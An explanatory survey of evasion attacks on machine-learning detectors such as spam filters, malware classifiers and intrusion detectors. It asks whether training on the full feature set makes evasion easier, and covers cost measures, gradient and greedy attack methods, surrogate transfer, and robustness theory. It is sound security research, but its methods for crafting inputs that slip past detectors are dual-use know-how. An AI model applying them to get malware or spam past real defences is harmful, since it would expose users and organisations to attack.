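# Feature manipulation in evasion attacks, and whether using all features makes them easier

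## Evasion attacks and the choice of features

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained classifier mislabels it, without changing the classifier itself. In the standard examples, which come from computer security, a spammer rewords a message until the spam filter delivers it, or a malware writer alters a file until a detector passes it as harmless. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the early work to 1988, and then to 2004, when two groups of researchers showed that the simple classifiers in spam filters could be evaded. By 2013 others had found efficient attacks on neural networks too. All these classifiers work from a set of measurements, called features, and someone has to decide how many to use. Whether using all of them makes evasion easier is disputed.

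Evasion differs from poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the classifier learns the wrong patterns. NIST places poisoning in the training stage and evasion after deployment. An evading attacker therefore cannot change the classifier or the features its designer chose.

### From an object to a list of numbers

A feature is one measured property of an input, and the list of all its measured values is the input's feature vector.

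Emails are usually represented as a "bag of words", which ignores word order. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016) used this representation for a public collection of about 75,000 messages. They took every word in the first 5,000 emails as a feature, which gave them more than 20,000 features. Each feature is 1 if the word occurs in a message and 0 if it does not. They then cut the list to 500 words to keep the computation manageable, without a significant loss of accuracy.

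Describing a program file takes more varied measurements. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 3.2 million files, represents each file as 2,568 numbers, up from 2,381 in the previous version. Some describe how often each byte value occurs. Others come from a search for 76 informative strings or patterns, from the header fields of a Windows program, or from its digital signature (for instance, whether the certificate is self-signed). Another 88 record the errors and warnings raised when software tries to parse the file.

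Intrusion detectors look for attacks in network traffic, often by examining flows, each of which is a record of one exchange between two machines. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) started with a public dataset of flows and dropped columns, such as timestamps, that would not carry over to new traffic. They split each categorical column into several yes-or-no columns and added the destination's geographic region, for a total of 123 features.

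Feature sets of this size are fairly recent. In *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) wrote that few fields used more than 40 features in 1997, while most of the papers they were introducing used hundreds to tens of thousands.

The "full feature set" means everything the designer measures, which is still much less than everything about the object. *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) distinguishes between first choosing what to measure and then choosing which measurements to keep. If no feature deals with misspellings, a spammer who writes "prof1t" for "profit" exploits a gap in the first choice, and selecting more carefully among the existing features cannot close it.

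### Score and boundary

Many classifiers reach their label by way of a single number. A discriminant function g takes the feature vector x and returns a score; if g(x) is zero or more the label is "malicious", and if it is below zero the label is "legitimate". The decision boundary is the set of points where g(x) = 0. In the simplest case, the linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

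Here d is the number of features, each weight w determines how much its feature raises or lowers the score, and b is a constant.

Take a toy spam filter with four features, the words "cheap", "winner", "meeting" and "thesis", and suppose that training has produced

g(x) = 2.0x₁ + 1.0x₂ − 1.0x₃ − 1.5x₄ − 0.5

A message that contains "cheap" and "winner" but neither of the other words has the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) and a score of 2.5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer misspells "cheap", x₁ drops to 0 and the score to 0.5, which is still high enough to be blocked. Adding "thesis" as well lowers the score to −1.0, and the message gets through. No single change would have been enough, so the smallest change that gets this message past the filter is two words.

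An attacker can exploit a feature if they can change it and it affects the score. Here the spammer can exploit all four words. If the scam made no sense without the word "winner", however, the spammer couldn't remove it, even though it would still affect the score.

A linear boundary is a straight line with two features and a plane with three. Neural networks and many other classifiers have curved boundaries, so the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others. The rule about the sign of g(x) stays the same.

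### Four ways to measure a change

For a bag of words, one can measure a change by counting the words that differ. For most file and traffic features, which take many values, the size of a change depends on how one measures it. Suppose a file has four features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker moves it from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1). The difference is (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). The table compares this change with a second one, in which an attacker changes each of 100 features by 0.05.

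| Cost | What it measures | Two features changed, by 0.3 and 0.4 | 100 features changed, by 0.05 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 | 100 |
| L1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.7 | 5 |
| L2 | Euclidean length: square root of the sum of squares | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.05 |

The two changes are equally large under L2. Under L1 the second is about seven times as large as the first, and under L-infinity it is an eighth as large. An attacker with a fixed L-infinity budget can make small changes to every feature without using more of the budget, whereas under L0 each additional feature changed uses the same amount of the budget, however small the change. The choice of measure therefore partly determines whether a large feature set looks dangerous.

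The right distance measure depends on what the attacker finds hard. Zhang and colleagues recommend L1 when changing a few features a lot is easier than changing most of them a little, and L2 otherwise. With yes-or-no features, L0 and L1 are equal because both count the words changed, and L-infinity doesn't help because it equals 1 for any change.

### The attacker

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal is to have a malicious input labelled legitimate. A careful attacker aims for a score well below zero, because although just crossing the boundary is enough, the designer could undo that by shifting the threshold slightly. The attacker may know the features, the type of classifier, the training data or the learned weights. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can train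 a substitute classifier and attack that.

An attacker's capability is what the attacker can alter and by how much. Biggio and colleagues note that most earlier studies let the attacker change any feature and limited only the total amount of change. Attackers have less freedom with real inputs. Biggio and colleagues tested PDF files, where an attacker cannot feasibly remove content and where adding content may change several features at once.

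The last point depends on the difference between the problem space, which contains real objects such as emails, programs and network traffic, and the feature space, which contains the vectors computed from them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write the mapping from objects to vectors as a function φ, so that an object z has the feature vector φ(z) = x. Finding a vector that would escape detection is comparatively easy, but the attacker has to send an object. For software, φ generally cannot be inverted, because several programs may share one vector and some vectors correspond to no program. The altered program must also still work as intended. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes the same obstacle for network packets. The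 toy spam filter does not show this difficulty, because changing one word there changes exactly one feature.

### Why designers drop features

Feature selection means choosing which features to train on, and it was common practice long before anyone asked whether it helps attackers. Guyon and Elisseeff write that its purpose is to improve predictions, make them faster and cheaper, and give a clearer view of what produced the data.

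Removing features can improve a model's predictions. In *Feature Selection*, a survey of the methods, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2016) explain this by the "curse of dimensionality". As the number of features grows, a fixed number of training examples becomes more thinly scattered, and a model with many features tends to overfit, learning accidents of the training set that do not recur in new data. Many features also contribute little, because they are either irrelevant to the label or redundant, closely tracking a feature the model already has.

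In the network data of elShehaby and Matrawy, 12 of the 123 features accounted for about 95% of the total importance, as measured by a standard statistical test. Detectors trained on those 12 alone still labelled more than 99.5% of the traffic correctly. However, their F1 score, which falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms, was between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with at least 0.995 for detectors trained on 30 or more features.

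Features that seem redundant can still be useful, though. Guyon and Elisseeff show that if n features measure the same thing with independent noise, averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so each feature still contributes. Only perfectly correlated features add nothing. The paper also constructs cases in which a feature that is useless by itself improves the classifier when combined with another.

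Methods of selection fall into three families, according to how closely they involve the classifier.

A filter ranks the features by some statistic of the data before any training, and the designer keeps the highest-ranked ones. Zhang and colleagues cut 20,000 words to 500 this way, using information gain, which measures how much knowing whether a word occurs reduces the uncertainty about whether the message is spam. Filters are quick, but the features they rank highest may not be the best ones for the classifier.

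A wrapper tests subsets of features by training the classifier on each and measuring how well it predicts. Trying every subset is infeasible because d features have 2^d subsets, which is more than 10^150 for 500 features. Designers therefore search greedily. Forward selection starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that helps most, while backward elimination starts with all of them and repeatedly removes the one that matters least. Both take a lot of computation because they retrain the classifier for every candidate subset.

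In an embedded method the selection happens inside the training itself. The best-known example is Lasso, which picks the weights w that minimise

C(w) + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

where C(w) is the error on the training data and λ sets the price of large weights. The penalty pushes the weights of the less useful features to zero, and those features drop out; a higher λ leaves fewer of them standing. The sum in brackets is an L1 measure, the same formula as the L1 cost above, but here it applies to the classifier's weights and has nothing to do with the size of an attacker's change.

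In their ordinary form, all three families select features for accuracy or a proxy statistic. They do not account for how well the resulting classifier resists attack.

### The question

Does training on the full feature set make evasion easier than training on a restricted set would?

In the toy filter, removing a feature could make evasion easier or harder. If the designer drops "thesis", the spammer loses the most effective word to add, but the designer then has to retrain the filter on the three remaining words, and the weights will change. The new filter might put so much weight on "cheap" that misspelling it is enough to evade detection, or it might spread the weight out so that the spammer has to change three words instead of two.

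Some researchers hold that using all features makes evasion easier, because each added feature gives the attacker another way to lower the score. Others reply that redundant features share the weight, so the attacker has to change more of them. A third view is that the number of features matters less than which ones the attacker can change.

Published studies disagree about whether using fewer features makes a classifier easier to evade. Zhang and colleagues report that it can, while Bao and colleagues and elShehaby and Matrawy argue that it makes evasion harder. Bao and colleagues also complain of "contradictory conclusions" in the earlier literature. At least part of the conflict comes from using different measures. Zhang and colleagues count the changes an attacker has to make, while Bao and colleagues divide the size of the change by the largest one possible for that number of features.

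## How an attacker uses knowledge of the features and the classifier

If a classifier uses only four words as features, an attacker can find the smallest change that evades it by trying every combination. With hundreds of features there are too many combinations to try, so researchers treat evasion as an optimisation problem, which they state in two ways.

### Cheapest change, or lowest score

In the minimum-cost version, the attacker looks for the smallest change that works. If x is the original input, x′ the altered one and c(x′, x) the cost of turning one into the other, the attacker solves

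minimise c(x′, x) subject to g(x′) < 0

The result is the cost of evasion for that input. Zhang and colleagues average this cost over the malicious samples to measure how hard a classifier is to evade.

In the budget version, the attacker decides in advance how much change to accept, c_max, and looks for the lowest score within that limit:

minimise g(x′) subject to c(x′, x) ≤ c_max

A researcher can solve this for increasing budgets and plot how the detection rate falls. The classifier is more secure if the rate falls more slowly.

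An attacker who knows g exactly can use either version. One who doesn't has to replace g with an estimate, ĝ, and the minimum-cost version then works badly. Its solution lies only just on the legitimate side of the estimated boundary, and the real boundary is bound to differ slightly, so Zhang and colleagues expect such points to evade the real classifier only rarely. In the budget version, the attacker uses any remaining budget to lower the estimated score further, which leaves room for error in the estimate.

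### The linear case

For a linear classifier, g(x) = w·x + b, the cost of evasion has an exact formula. Suppose the original input has the score m, which is zero or more because the classifier detects it. If the attacker adds a change δ, the new score is

g(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ + b = m + w·δ

where w·δ is short for w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d. To reach the boundary, the attacker has to make w·δ equal to −m. It remains to work out how far a change of a given size, say ε, can lower the score, and that depends on how one measures size.

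Under L-infinity cost, the attacker may move every feature by up to ε, so they move each one by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the score. Moving feature i lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, so the total drop is ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). Setting this equal to m gives a cost of m / (|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

Under L1 cost, the absolute changes to all the features can add up to at most ε. Changing feature i by one unit can lower the score by |wᵢ|, so the attacker does best to change only the feature with the largest |wᵢ|. Evasion then requires a total change of m / max|wᵢ|.

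Under L2 cost, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the drop to ε‖w‖₂, and the attacker achieves this maximum by moving directly opposite to w. The cost of reaching the decision boundary is m / ‖w‖₂, and Zhang and colleagues give the endpoint as x′ = x − g(x)w / ‖w‖₂².

Each time, the attacker divides m by some measure of the size of the weights, which mathematicians call the dual norm. If the attacker can change only some of the features, the weights of the others drop out. Writing S for the set of features that the attacker can change, and w_S for their weights,

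cost of evasion = m / (dual norm of w_S)

A designer's choice of features can therefore affect the cost through the starting score m, through the weights, and through the membership of S.

The formula assumes that features vary continuously and without limit. It also takes the attacker only as far as the boundary, where the score is zero and the label is still "malicious", so a successful attack needs a slightly larger change. The formula has no version for L0 cost, which is the number of features changed. If features could take any value, changing any one feature with a nonzero weight far enough would always be sufficient. With yes-or-no features, one has to count how many must change.

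### A spam filter worked by hand

Take a filter with five words and these weights:

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| winner | +2.0 |
| free | +1.5 |
| meeting | −1.0 |
| invoice | −0.8 |
| regards | −0.7 |

The constant b is −0.5. An email that contains "winner" and "free" scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 3.0, and the filter blocks it.

Removing "winner" lowers the score to 1.0, and removing "free" as well lowers it to −0.5, so the email gets through after two changes. No other pair of changes works. The closest alternative, removing "winner" and adding "meeting", brings the score to exactly zero, which the filter still blocks.

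If the spammer must keep the word "winner", the attack takes three changes, for instance removing "free" and adding "meeting" and "invoice", which gives a score of −0.3. If the spammer must keep both words, they can only add the three benign ones. Adding all three lowers the score by 2.5, to 0.5, so the attack fails no matter how many changes the spammer is willing to make.

The dual-norm formula gives the following costs for the same email.

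| Cost | All five words changeable | Only the three benign words changeable |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 3.0 / 6.0 = 0.5 | 3.0 / 2.5 = 1.2 |
| L2 | 3.0 / 2.89 = 1.04 | 3.0 / 1.46 = 2.06 |
| L1 | 3.0 / 2.0 = 1.5 | 3.0 / 1.0 = 3.0 |

These figures treat the features as continuous, so for words they are only lower bounds. An L1 distance of 1.5 means moving "winner" from 1 to −0.5, but a word can only be present or absent, so the attacker has to change two words. The L-infinity distance of 1.2 in the right-hand column is more than a yes-or-no feature can move, which is why adding all three benign words fails. A filter that counted occurrences would be easier to fool, because the spammer could write "meeting" four times and reach a score of −1.0 without removing anything.

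Under the budget version, a spammer gets a score of 1.0 if one change is allowed, −0.5 with two, −1.5 with three, −2.3 with four and −3.0 with all five. An attacker who makes only as many changes as evasion requires stops at two. Making three or four adds a safety margin, which is useful if the attacker is guessing the weights.

### Following the gradient

Attackers can treat even a nonlinear classifier as linear close to the current point. The gradient of g, written ∇g(x), lists how fast the score rises as each feature increases from its current value. For a linear classifier, the gradient is w at every point.

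Biggio and colleagues solve the budget version by gradient descent. Starting at the original input, they compute the gradient and take a small step in the opposite direction, which lowers the score. If the step goes over the budget, they move the point back to the edge of the permitted region. They repeat this from the new point until the score stops falling. Zhang and colleagues adapt the procedure to the minimum-cost version. While the point is still on the malicious side, they take steps that lower the score. Once it has crossed, they step back towards the original input to make the change smaller.

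Neither procedure is guaranteed to find the best answer, or any answer. The search can stop at a local minimum where the score is still above zero, or on a plateau where the gradient is too close to zero to guide it. To deal with this, Zhang and colleagues run the search twice, once from the original input and once from the nearest sample that the classifier labels legitimate, and keep whichever result is closer to the original.

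Biggio and colleagues instead change what the attacker minimises. They subtract from the score a term that grows as the point gets closer to known legitimate samples, and they call the effect mimicry. It moves the search off plateaus and keeps it away from regions with little training data, where the score is more or less arbitrary and estimates of it are unreliable. However, the path is less direct and usually takes more changes. In their example, the attacker alters a handwritten 3 so that a classifier will label it a 7. The image altered without mimicry fools the classifier but barely resembles a 7, while the one altered with mimicry looks like a mixture of the two digits.

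The variant in widest use today is projected gradient descent. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, describe it as the foundation of the best current attacks. In its usual form each step is

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇L(x)) )

where L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier's answer is, α is the step size, and Π moves the point back within the budget. Because the formula uses only the sign of each slope, every feature with a non-zero slope moves by the same amount. This is the best move against a linear classifier under L-infinity cost, applied over and over to a curved one.

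Limiting only the size of the change suits images better than tables of measurements, in which one column may hold a yes or no and the next a number in the thousands. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore also require the altered input to satisfy a list of rules about which combinations of values can occur. They measure the size of a change by combining the number of features changed with the largest single change, because attacks limited by L2 or L-infinity tend to alter many features, and attacks limited by L0 tend to alter a few by large amounts.

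### One feature at a time

When a feature records whether a word is in an email, an attacker can't change it by a small amount. The attacker could test every combination of changes near the current point, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Zhang and colleagues instead use the gradient to choose which changes to test. They select the features with the steepest slopes, try changing each one by itself, keep the change that helps the attacker most, and repeat.

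For the spam filter above, this greedy search removes "winner" and then "free". The search is always optimal for a linear classifier with yes-or-no features, because each change lowers the score by a fixed amount regardless of the others. With nonlinear classifiers, it can miss the best attack. If two words lower the score only when both are present, adding either alone doesn't help, so the search may never try the pair.

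A decision tree compares features with thresholds, so its score stays constant until a feature crosses one and then jumps. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use it to choose which changes to make. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), an evaluation of intrusion detectors, instead reads the thresholds out of the trained model. For each feature in turn, the search tries values just below and just above the thresholds within reach and keeps whichever gives the lowest score. It goes through the features three times and changes only the 42 that an attacker could control, such as the size and timing of outgoing packets.

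### What the attacker knows

All these methods need g, or something close to it. "Perfect knowledge" and "limited knowledge" roughly describe how close the attacker can get. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) replaces these labels with four separate dimensions, whose initials give the FAIL model its name.

- **Features**: which of the features the attacker knows about.
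- **Algorithm**: how much the attacker knows about the learning method, including whether the trained parameters (the weights, in a linear classifier) are secret.
- **Instances**: which training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage**: which features the attacker can change.

An attacker who knows the classifier's parameters does not need the training data. One who knows the features, the learning method and the training data can usually train a close copy of the classifier, so keeping only the parameters secret gives little protection. According to Suciu and colleagues, security companies keep features secret more often than algorithms. A commercial malware detector may combine features that anyone could guess, such as which system functions a program calls, with secret ones, such as a reputation score for the file.

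An attacker may know about a feature but be unable to change it. For example, a spammer may know that a filter checks the age of the sender's account but have no way to alter that age. An attacker can also change an unknown feature by accident, since one edit to a file may affect several measurements. In the linear formula, leverage determines the set S, while the other three dimensions determine how well the attacker can estimate w.

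An attacker who doesn't know about a feature overlooks a possible change and misjudges how far the score must fall. Suppose the spammer has the right weights for four of the five words but doesn't know that "free" counts. The spammer calculates that the email scores 1.5 and that removing "winner" would lower the score to −0.5. The real score after that change is 1.0, so the filter blocks the message. A spammer who could make three changes would remove "winner" and add "meeting" and "invoice", for an estimated score of −2.3. The real score would be −0.8, so the message would get through despite the mistake.

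### Early experiments with surrogates

Researchers call the attacker's substitute classifier a surrogate, and say an attack transfers if it also fools the target. The surrogate needs training data of roughly the same kind as the target's. If the attacker can submit samples to the target and see the labels it returns, those labels are better to train on than the true ones, because the surrogate should reproduce the target's errors too.

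Biggio and colleagues tested this in 2013 on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. The simulated attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 of them. The experimenters set each detector's threshold so that it raised false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files.

With perfect knowledge, an attacker could evade a linear classifier almost every time by adding five to ten keywords. As the L1 formula implies, the attack simply raised the count of the most useful keyword to its cap of 100, then moved on to the next. A support vector machine with a curved boundary was somewhat harder to evade. Neural networks seemed much more robust, but mostly because their scores were so flat that gradient descent stalled early. Adding the mimicry term let the attack get past these flat regions and evade the networks much more often.

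With limited knowledge, the attacker knew the features and the type of classifier, and trained a surrogate on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target had. Without mimicry, evasion was only slightly less likely than with perfect knowledge. This result did much to discredit secrecy as a defence, but the test favoured the attacker, who had the complete list of features and trained the surrogate on files from the same collection as the target's.

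Suciu and colleagues gave the attacker only part of the feature list. Their target was a neural network that recognised handwritten digits, using pixels as features. They ran an existing attack 100 times in each condition. It repeatedly changes the pairs of pixels that most strongly push the network towards a chosen wrong answer. The attacker checked whether each altered image fooled the surrogate, and the experimenters then tested it on the target.

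| What the attacker had | Success on the attacker's own model | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 80% | 80% |
| No knowledge of the outer 3 rows of pixels on each side | 67% | 3% |
| No knowledge of the outer 6 rows on each side | 86% | 7% |
| A surrogate with one layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| A surrogate with half as many neurons in some of its layers | 82% | 20% |
| Only 70% of the training images | 93% | 18% |

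Suciu and colleagues conclude that hiding features is a promising defence, but the fall in success from 80% to 3% overstates its effect. With full knowledge, the attacker worked on the target itself. In every other row the attacker had to train a surrogate, which alone reduced success to between 10% and 20%. Hiding pixels accounts for the further fall to 3% or 7%. That is still a large relative drop, particularly as the edges of these images are nearly always blank.

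They also tested leverage, this time with an attacker who fully knew the target. When the attacker could change only the central 18% of the image, 4% of attacks succeeded. With 41% of the image, the rate was 34%. With 62%, it was 80%, the same as with no restriction, so losing control of more than a third of the features did not reduce the attacker's success. The experimenters applied each restriction by removing the forbidden changes from a finished attack. An attacker who searched only among the permitted pixels would probably have done better at 18% and 41%.

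### Recent measurements

A surrogate still works, though imperfectly, when it is a different type of model from the target. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attacked a malware detector built from decision trees by using a surrogate neural network trained on the detector's labels. Both models used the same 30 features. The detector mislabeled up to 52.9% of samples after a single gradient step, but only up to 45.2% after ten smaller steps. These rates include samples that it mislabeled before any attack, which made up about 12% of the clean data.

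Alevcan and colleagues think that the ten-step attack overfits to the surrogate. If so, the advice to push the estimated score as low as possible holds only up to a point, after which the attacker is exploiting errors in the estimate. But the single-step attack may have done better simply because it moved further, since the ten-step attack's changes were about 21% shorter in Euclidean length under the same L-infinity budget.

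How much an attacker loses by knowing only some of the features depends on which ones are missing. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, studied a model that predicts the quality of a wine from 11 chemical measurements. The model outputs a number rather than a label, so they measured success by how close the attacker could bring the wine's estimated quality to a target of 3, starting from about 1.4. An attacker who knew only the seven most predictive measurements got to within 0.43 on average. One who knew only the seven least predictive missed by 1.36, so the attack barely moved the estimate. Since both attackers knew seven features, the number of known features alone is a poor measure of the threat. An attacker with a third of the training data missed by 0.73, and not knowing the network's structure made almost no difference.

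In some systems the attacker supplies only part of the input, as when two organisations hold different features of the same customers and compute predictions jointly without showing each other their data. *VTarbel* (2025) simulates an attack by one organisation that knows and controls only its own features. With 60% of the features, the attacker obtained the desired label in 91% to 92% of cases on two datasets. The attack succeeded less often when the attacker held fewer features, partly because its surrogate model became less accurate and partly because the other organisation's unaltered features counteracted the false ones.

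*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested seven Android malware detectors with three feature sets, of 379, 10,000 and 11,912 features. The attacker first altered programs to evade a surrogate model, then submitted the successful ones unchanged to the target. When the surrogate had the same features and was the same type of model, but was trained on different data, 59.4% of the programs evaded the target. The rate was 44.7% with a different type of model and 42.5% with a different feature set, so not knowing the feature set reduced evasion about as much as not knowing the algorithm. This fits *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (2025), which says that attacks transfer best between models that share features and give them similar importance.

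Attacks succeed much more often if the attacker can try again. McFadden and colleagues also trained a program on the surrogate to choose alterations, and let it submit up to 20 versions of each sample to the target, which returned only "malicious" or "benign". It succeeded in 96.6% of cases when the surrogate fully matched the target and in 78.8% when the feature set differed. The mismatch reduced success most when either the surrogate or the target used the 379-feature set. A program trained on this small set learned few of the changes that affect a larger one, and many changes learned on a larger set did not alter any feature in the small one. The small set was still vulnerable when the attacker used the same features, with a success rate of 92.5%, compared with 98.8% against the 10,000-feature set.

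In *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion*, North, Kaluskar and colleagues (2026) varied only how many features the attacker could see. A learning program probed a network while one of three detectors, each using 154 features, monitored the traffic. After every probe, the program received feedback on whether the detector had raised the alarm. The table gives the share of probes that passed as normal by the end of training, averaged over repeated runs.

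| Detector | No features visible | 20 most important visible | All 154 visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 92.9% | 61.9% | 76.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 84.3% | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Simple neural network | 97.6% | 96.3% | 98.3% |

Seeing every feature helped against the convolutional network, made little difference against the simple network, and coincided with a lower success rate against the decision trees. The 61.9% is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs. The drop from 92.9% to 76.9% is steadier, and may reflect the difficulty of learning from 154 numbers in only 500 short training rounds. A better-trained attacker should not do worse with the extra information, because it could ignore it. The left column is more informative, since the attacker there saw no features, only the detector's verdicts, and still got at least 84% of its probes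 past each detector.

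## The case that every added feature is another lever

An attacker who can change one more feature can still make every change that was possible before. So if the classifier and the input's starting score stay the same, the extra changeable feature can reduce the smallest change needed for evasion or leave it the same, but cannot increase it. This holds for straight and curved decision boundaries, whether the change is measured by L0, L1, L2 or L-infinity distance.

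For a linear classifier, the dual-norm formula shows how much a new feature reduces the minimum change needed for evasion. The feature's weight joins w_S, the weights the attacker can exploit. If changes are measured in the L-infinity or L2 norm, any nonzero weight reduces this minimum. In the L1 norm, a weight reduces it only if its absolute value is larger than that of every other weight in w_S.

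The spammer who had to keep both "winner" and "free" could lower the score from 3.0 to 0.5 by adding "meeting", "invoice" and "regards", but then had nothing else to try. Suppose the filter also counts a sixth word, "thanks", with a weight of −0.6. Adding all four benign words lowers the score by 3.1, to −0.1, and the email gets through. The required L-infinity change drops from 1.2 to 0.97, just within the maximum change of 1 for a yes-or-no feature, and the required L2 change drops from 2.06 to 1.90. The required L1 change stays at 3.0 because "meeting" still has the largest weight of the words the spammer can change.

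However, the designer would retrain the filter, and all six weights might change. If "thanks" and "regards" often appear in the same emails, training might split the old weight of −0.7 between them. The four benign words would then lower the score by 2.5, the same amount as three words did before, and the attack would fail again. The fixed-weights argument does not show whether adding a feature makes evasion easier, because it compares two attackers facing one classifier, whereas the designer is choosing between two classifiers.

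A stronger version of the view has to be about training. It would hold that a learning algorithm gives some weight to almost any predictive feature, and that as features are added, the weights shrink too slowly to offset the larger number of features. There is theory and evidence for both claims, nearly all of it from neural networks that classify images. An older argument tries to make the case without relying on the weights.

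### Features the task does not need

In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2017) start from what they call the oracle, which determines the true label and which a classifier is supposed to imitate. For photographs the oracle is usually a group of people, and for PDF malware it can be a virtual machine that opens the file and monitors what happens.

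In this framework, the classifier f₁ and the oracle f₂ each compute features from the object and then choose a label based on those features. The feature step is written g₁ for the classifier and g₂ for the oracle. Each feature space has its own distance, d₁ for the classifier and d₂ for the oracle. Two emails that differ only in their routing data may be far apart in a spam filter's feature space but identical to the person reading them.

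A successful attack is then a change that is small in the oracle's space and leaves the true label alone, but alters the classifier's label. Wang and colleagues call a classifier strong-robust if such changes hardly exist. Formally, for almost all pairs of inputs x and x′,

P( f₁(x) = f₁(x′) | f₂(x) = f₂(x′), d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)) < δ₂ ) > 1 − η

where δ₂ and η are small numbers. Their main theorem concerns classifiers that, except at rare boundary points, give the same label to points close together in their own feature space. Such a classifier is strong-robust if and only if any two inputs that are close for the oracle are also close for the classifier.

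Corollary 5.1 of the paper applies this to a classifier that uses every feature the oracle uses, plus at least one more. Changing only the extra feature of an input leaves the oracle's distance, d₂, at zero, but can move the input any distance in the classifier's feature space, including across the decision boundary. One unneeded feature is therefore enough to destroy strong-robustness, however accurate the classifier is. Wang and colleagues direct this result at security researchers, who they say wrongly assume that adding features always helps.

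They distinguish four cases.

| Features the classifier uses | Strong-robust? | Can it be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Some unneeded ones, and not all the needed ones | No | No |
| All the needed ones and some unneeded ones | No | Yes |
| Exactly the needed ones | Yes | Yes |
| Only some of the needed ones | Yes | No |

The second row describes the full feature set as its critics see it, accurate but open to attack. The last row shows the opposite mistake, a classifier that gives every input the same label, which makes it strong-robust but useless.

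If the corollary meant what it seems to mean, the dispute would be over.

 It proves less than that, for several reasons.

The definition measures the attacker's change only in the oracle's space, which lacks the extra feature, so changing that feature adds nothing to the measured change. In practice, an attacker may find the feature hard or impossible to change. For example, a reader can recognise a scam without knowing the age of the sender's account, so by the corollary a filter that uses the account's age is not strong-robust, even though the spammer cannot alter that age.

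The corollary also assumes that features can take any real value. The word "thanks" can only go from absent to present, and with a weight of −0.6, adding it alone gets an email past the filter only if the email scores less than 0.6. An extra feature with zero weight doesn't make the classifier easier to evade.

A single unneeded feature destroys strong-robustness, and adding more makes no further difference to it. The corollary shows that attacks exist, but it contains no quantity that gets worse as features are added. Almost every classifier in use must have at least one feature that its oracle doesn't need, so a full set of 10,000 features and a restricted set of 500 would normally both fail to be strongly robust. The result favours the restricted set only if the designer can remove every unneeded feature, which requires knowing how the oracle decides.

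Strong-robustness is also an incomplete goal, because the definition covers only pairs of inputs with the same true label. A classifier can satisfy it and still miss changes that alter the true label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) constructs an example in which the sign of one feature determines the true label, and an L-infinity change of slightly more than 0.5 can always flip it. A classifier in this example looks very robust because it keeps its accuracy on the original labels under changes of up to 0.99, but changes of that size can make it disagree with the oracle every time. A spammer could exploit the same weakness by starting from a legitimate email and adding the scam in words that the filter does not count, and dropping features from the filter makes this easier.

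### Small weights that add up

The fixed-weights argument needs a rule for how weights change as the number of features grows. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) derive one for neural networks at initialisation, just before training, when all the weights are random.

Designers choose the spread of these random weights so that signals neither fade nor blow up on their way through the network. For a neuron with d inputs, this means a variance proportional to 1/d, so a typical weight has a size of about 1/√d. Random noise in the inputs mostly cancels out, but an attacker's changes add up, as they do against a linear classifier. If every input moves by ε, the neuron's output moves by about

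ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d

With 100 inputs, a typical weight is about 0.1 and the attacker can move the output by 10ε. With 10,000 inputs, a typical weight is only 0.01, but the attacker can move the output by 100ε because there are a hundred times as many inputs to change. Earlier work predicted that this effect would grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d, because it overlooked that the weights shrink as d grows.

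Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same rule holds for whole networks. The L1 norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs (the sum of the absolute slopes) grows as √d. The proof covers fully connected and convolutional networks with almost any arrangement of layers, but not residual networks, which contain connections that skip layers.

The √d growth applies to an attacker with a fixed L-infinity budget. The same theorem implies that the Euclidean length of the gradient of the network's outputs does not depend on d, so extra inputs give no advantage to an attacker with a fixed L2 budget. The gradient's largest component falls as 1/√d, so extra inputs make the attack harder under a fixed L1 budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues get √d growth for every measure by letting the budget grow with the number of inputs, which keeps the typical change per pixel constant. That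 makes sense for images, where the attacker wants the changes to be invisible, but less sense for malware, where every extra change may mean extra work for the attacker.

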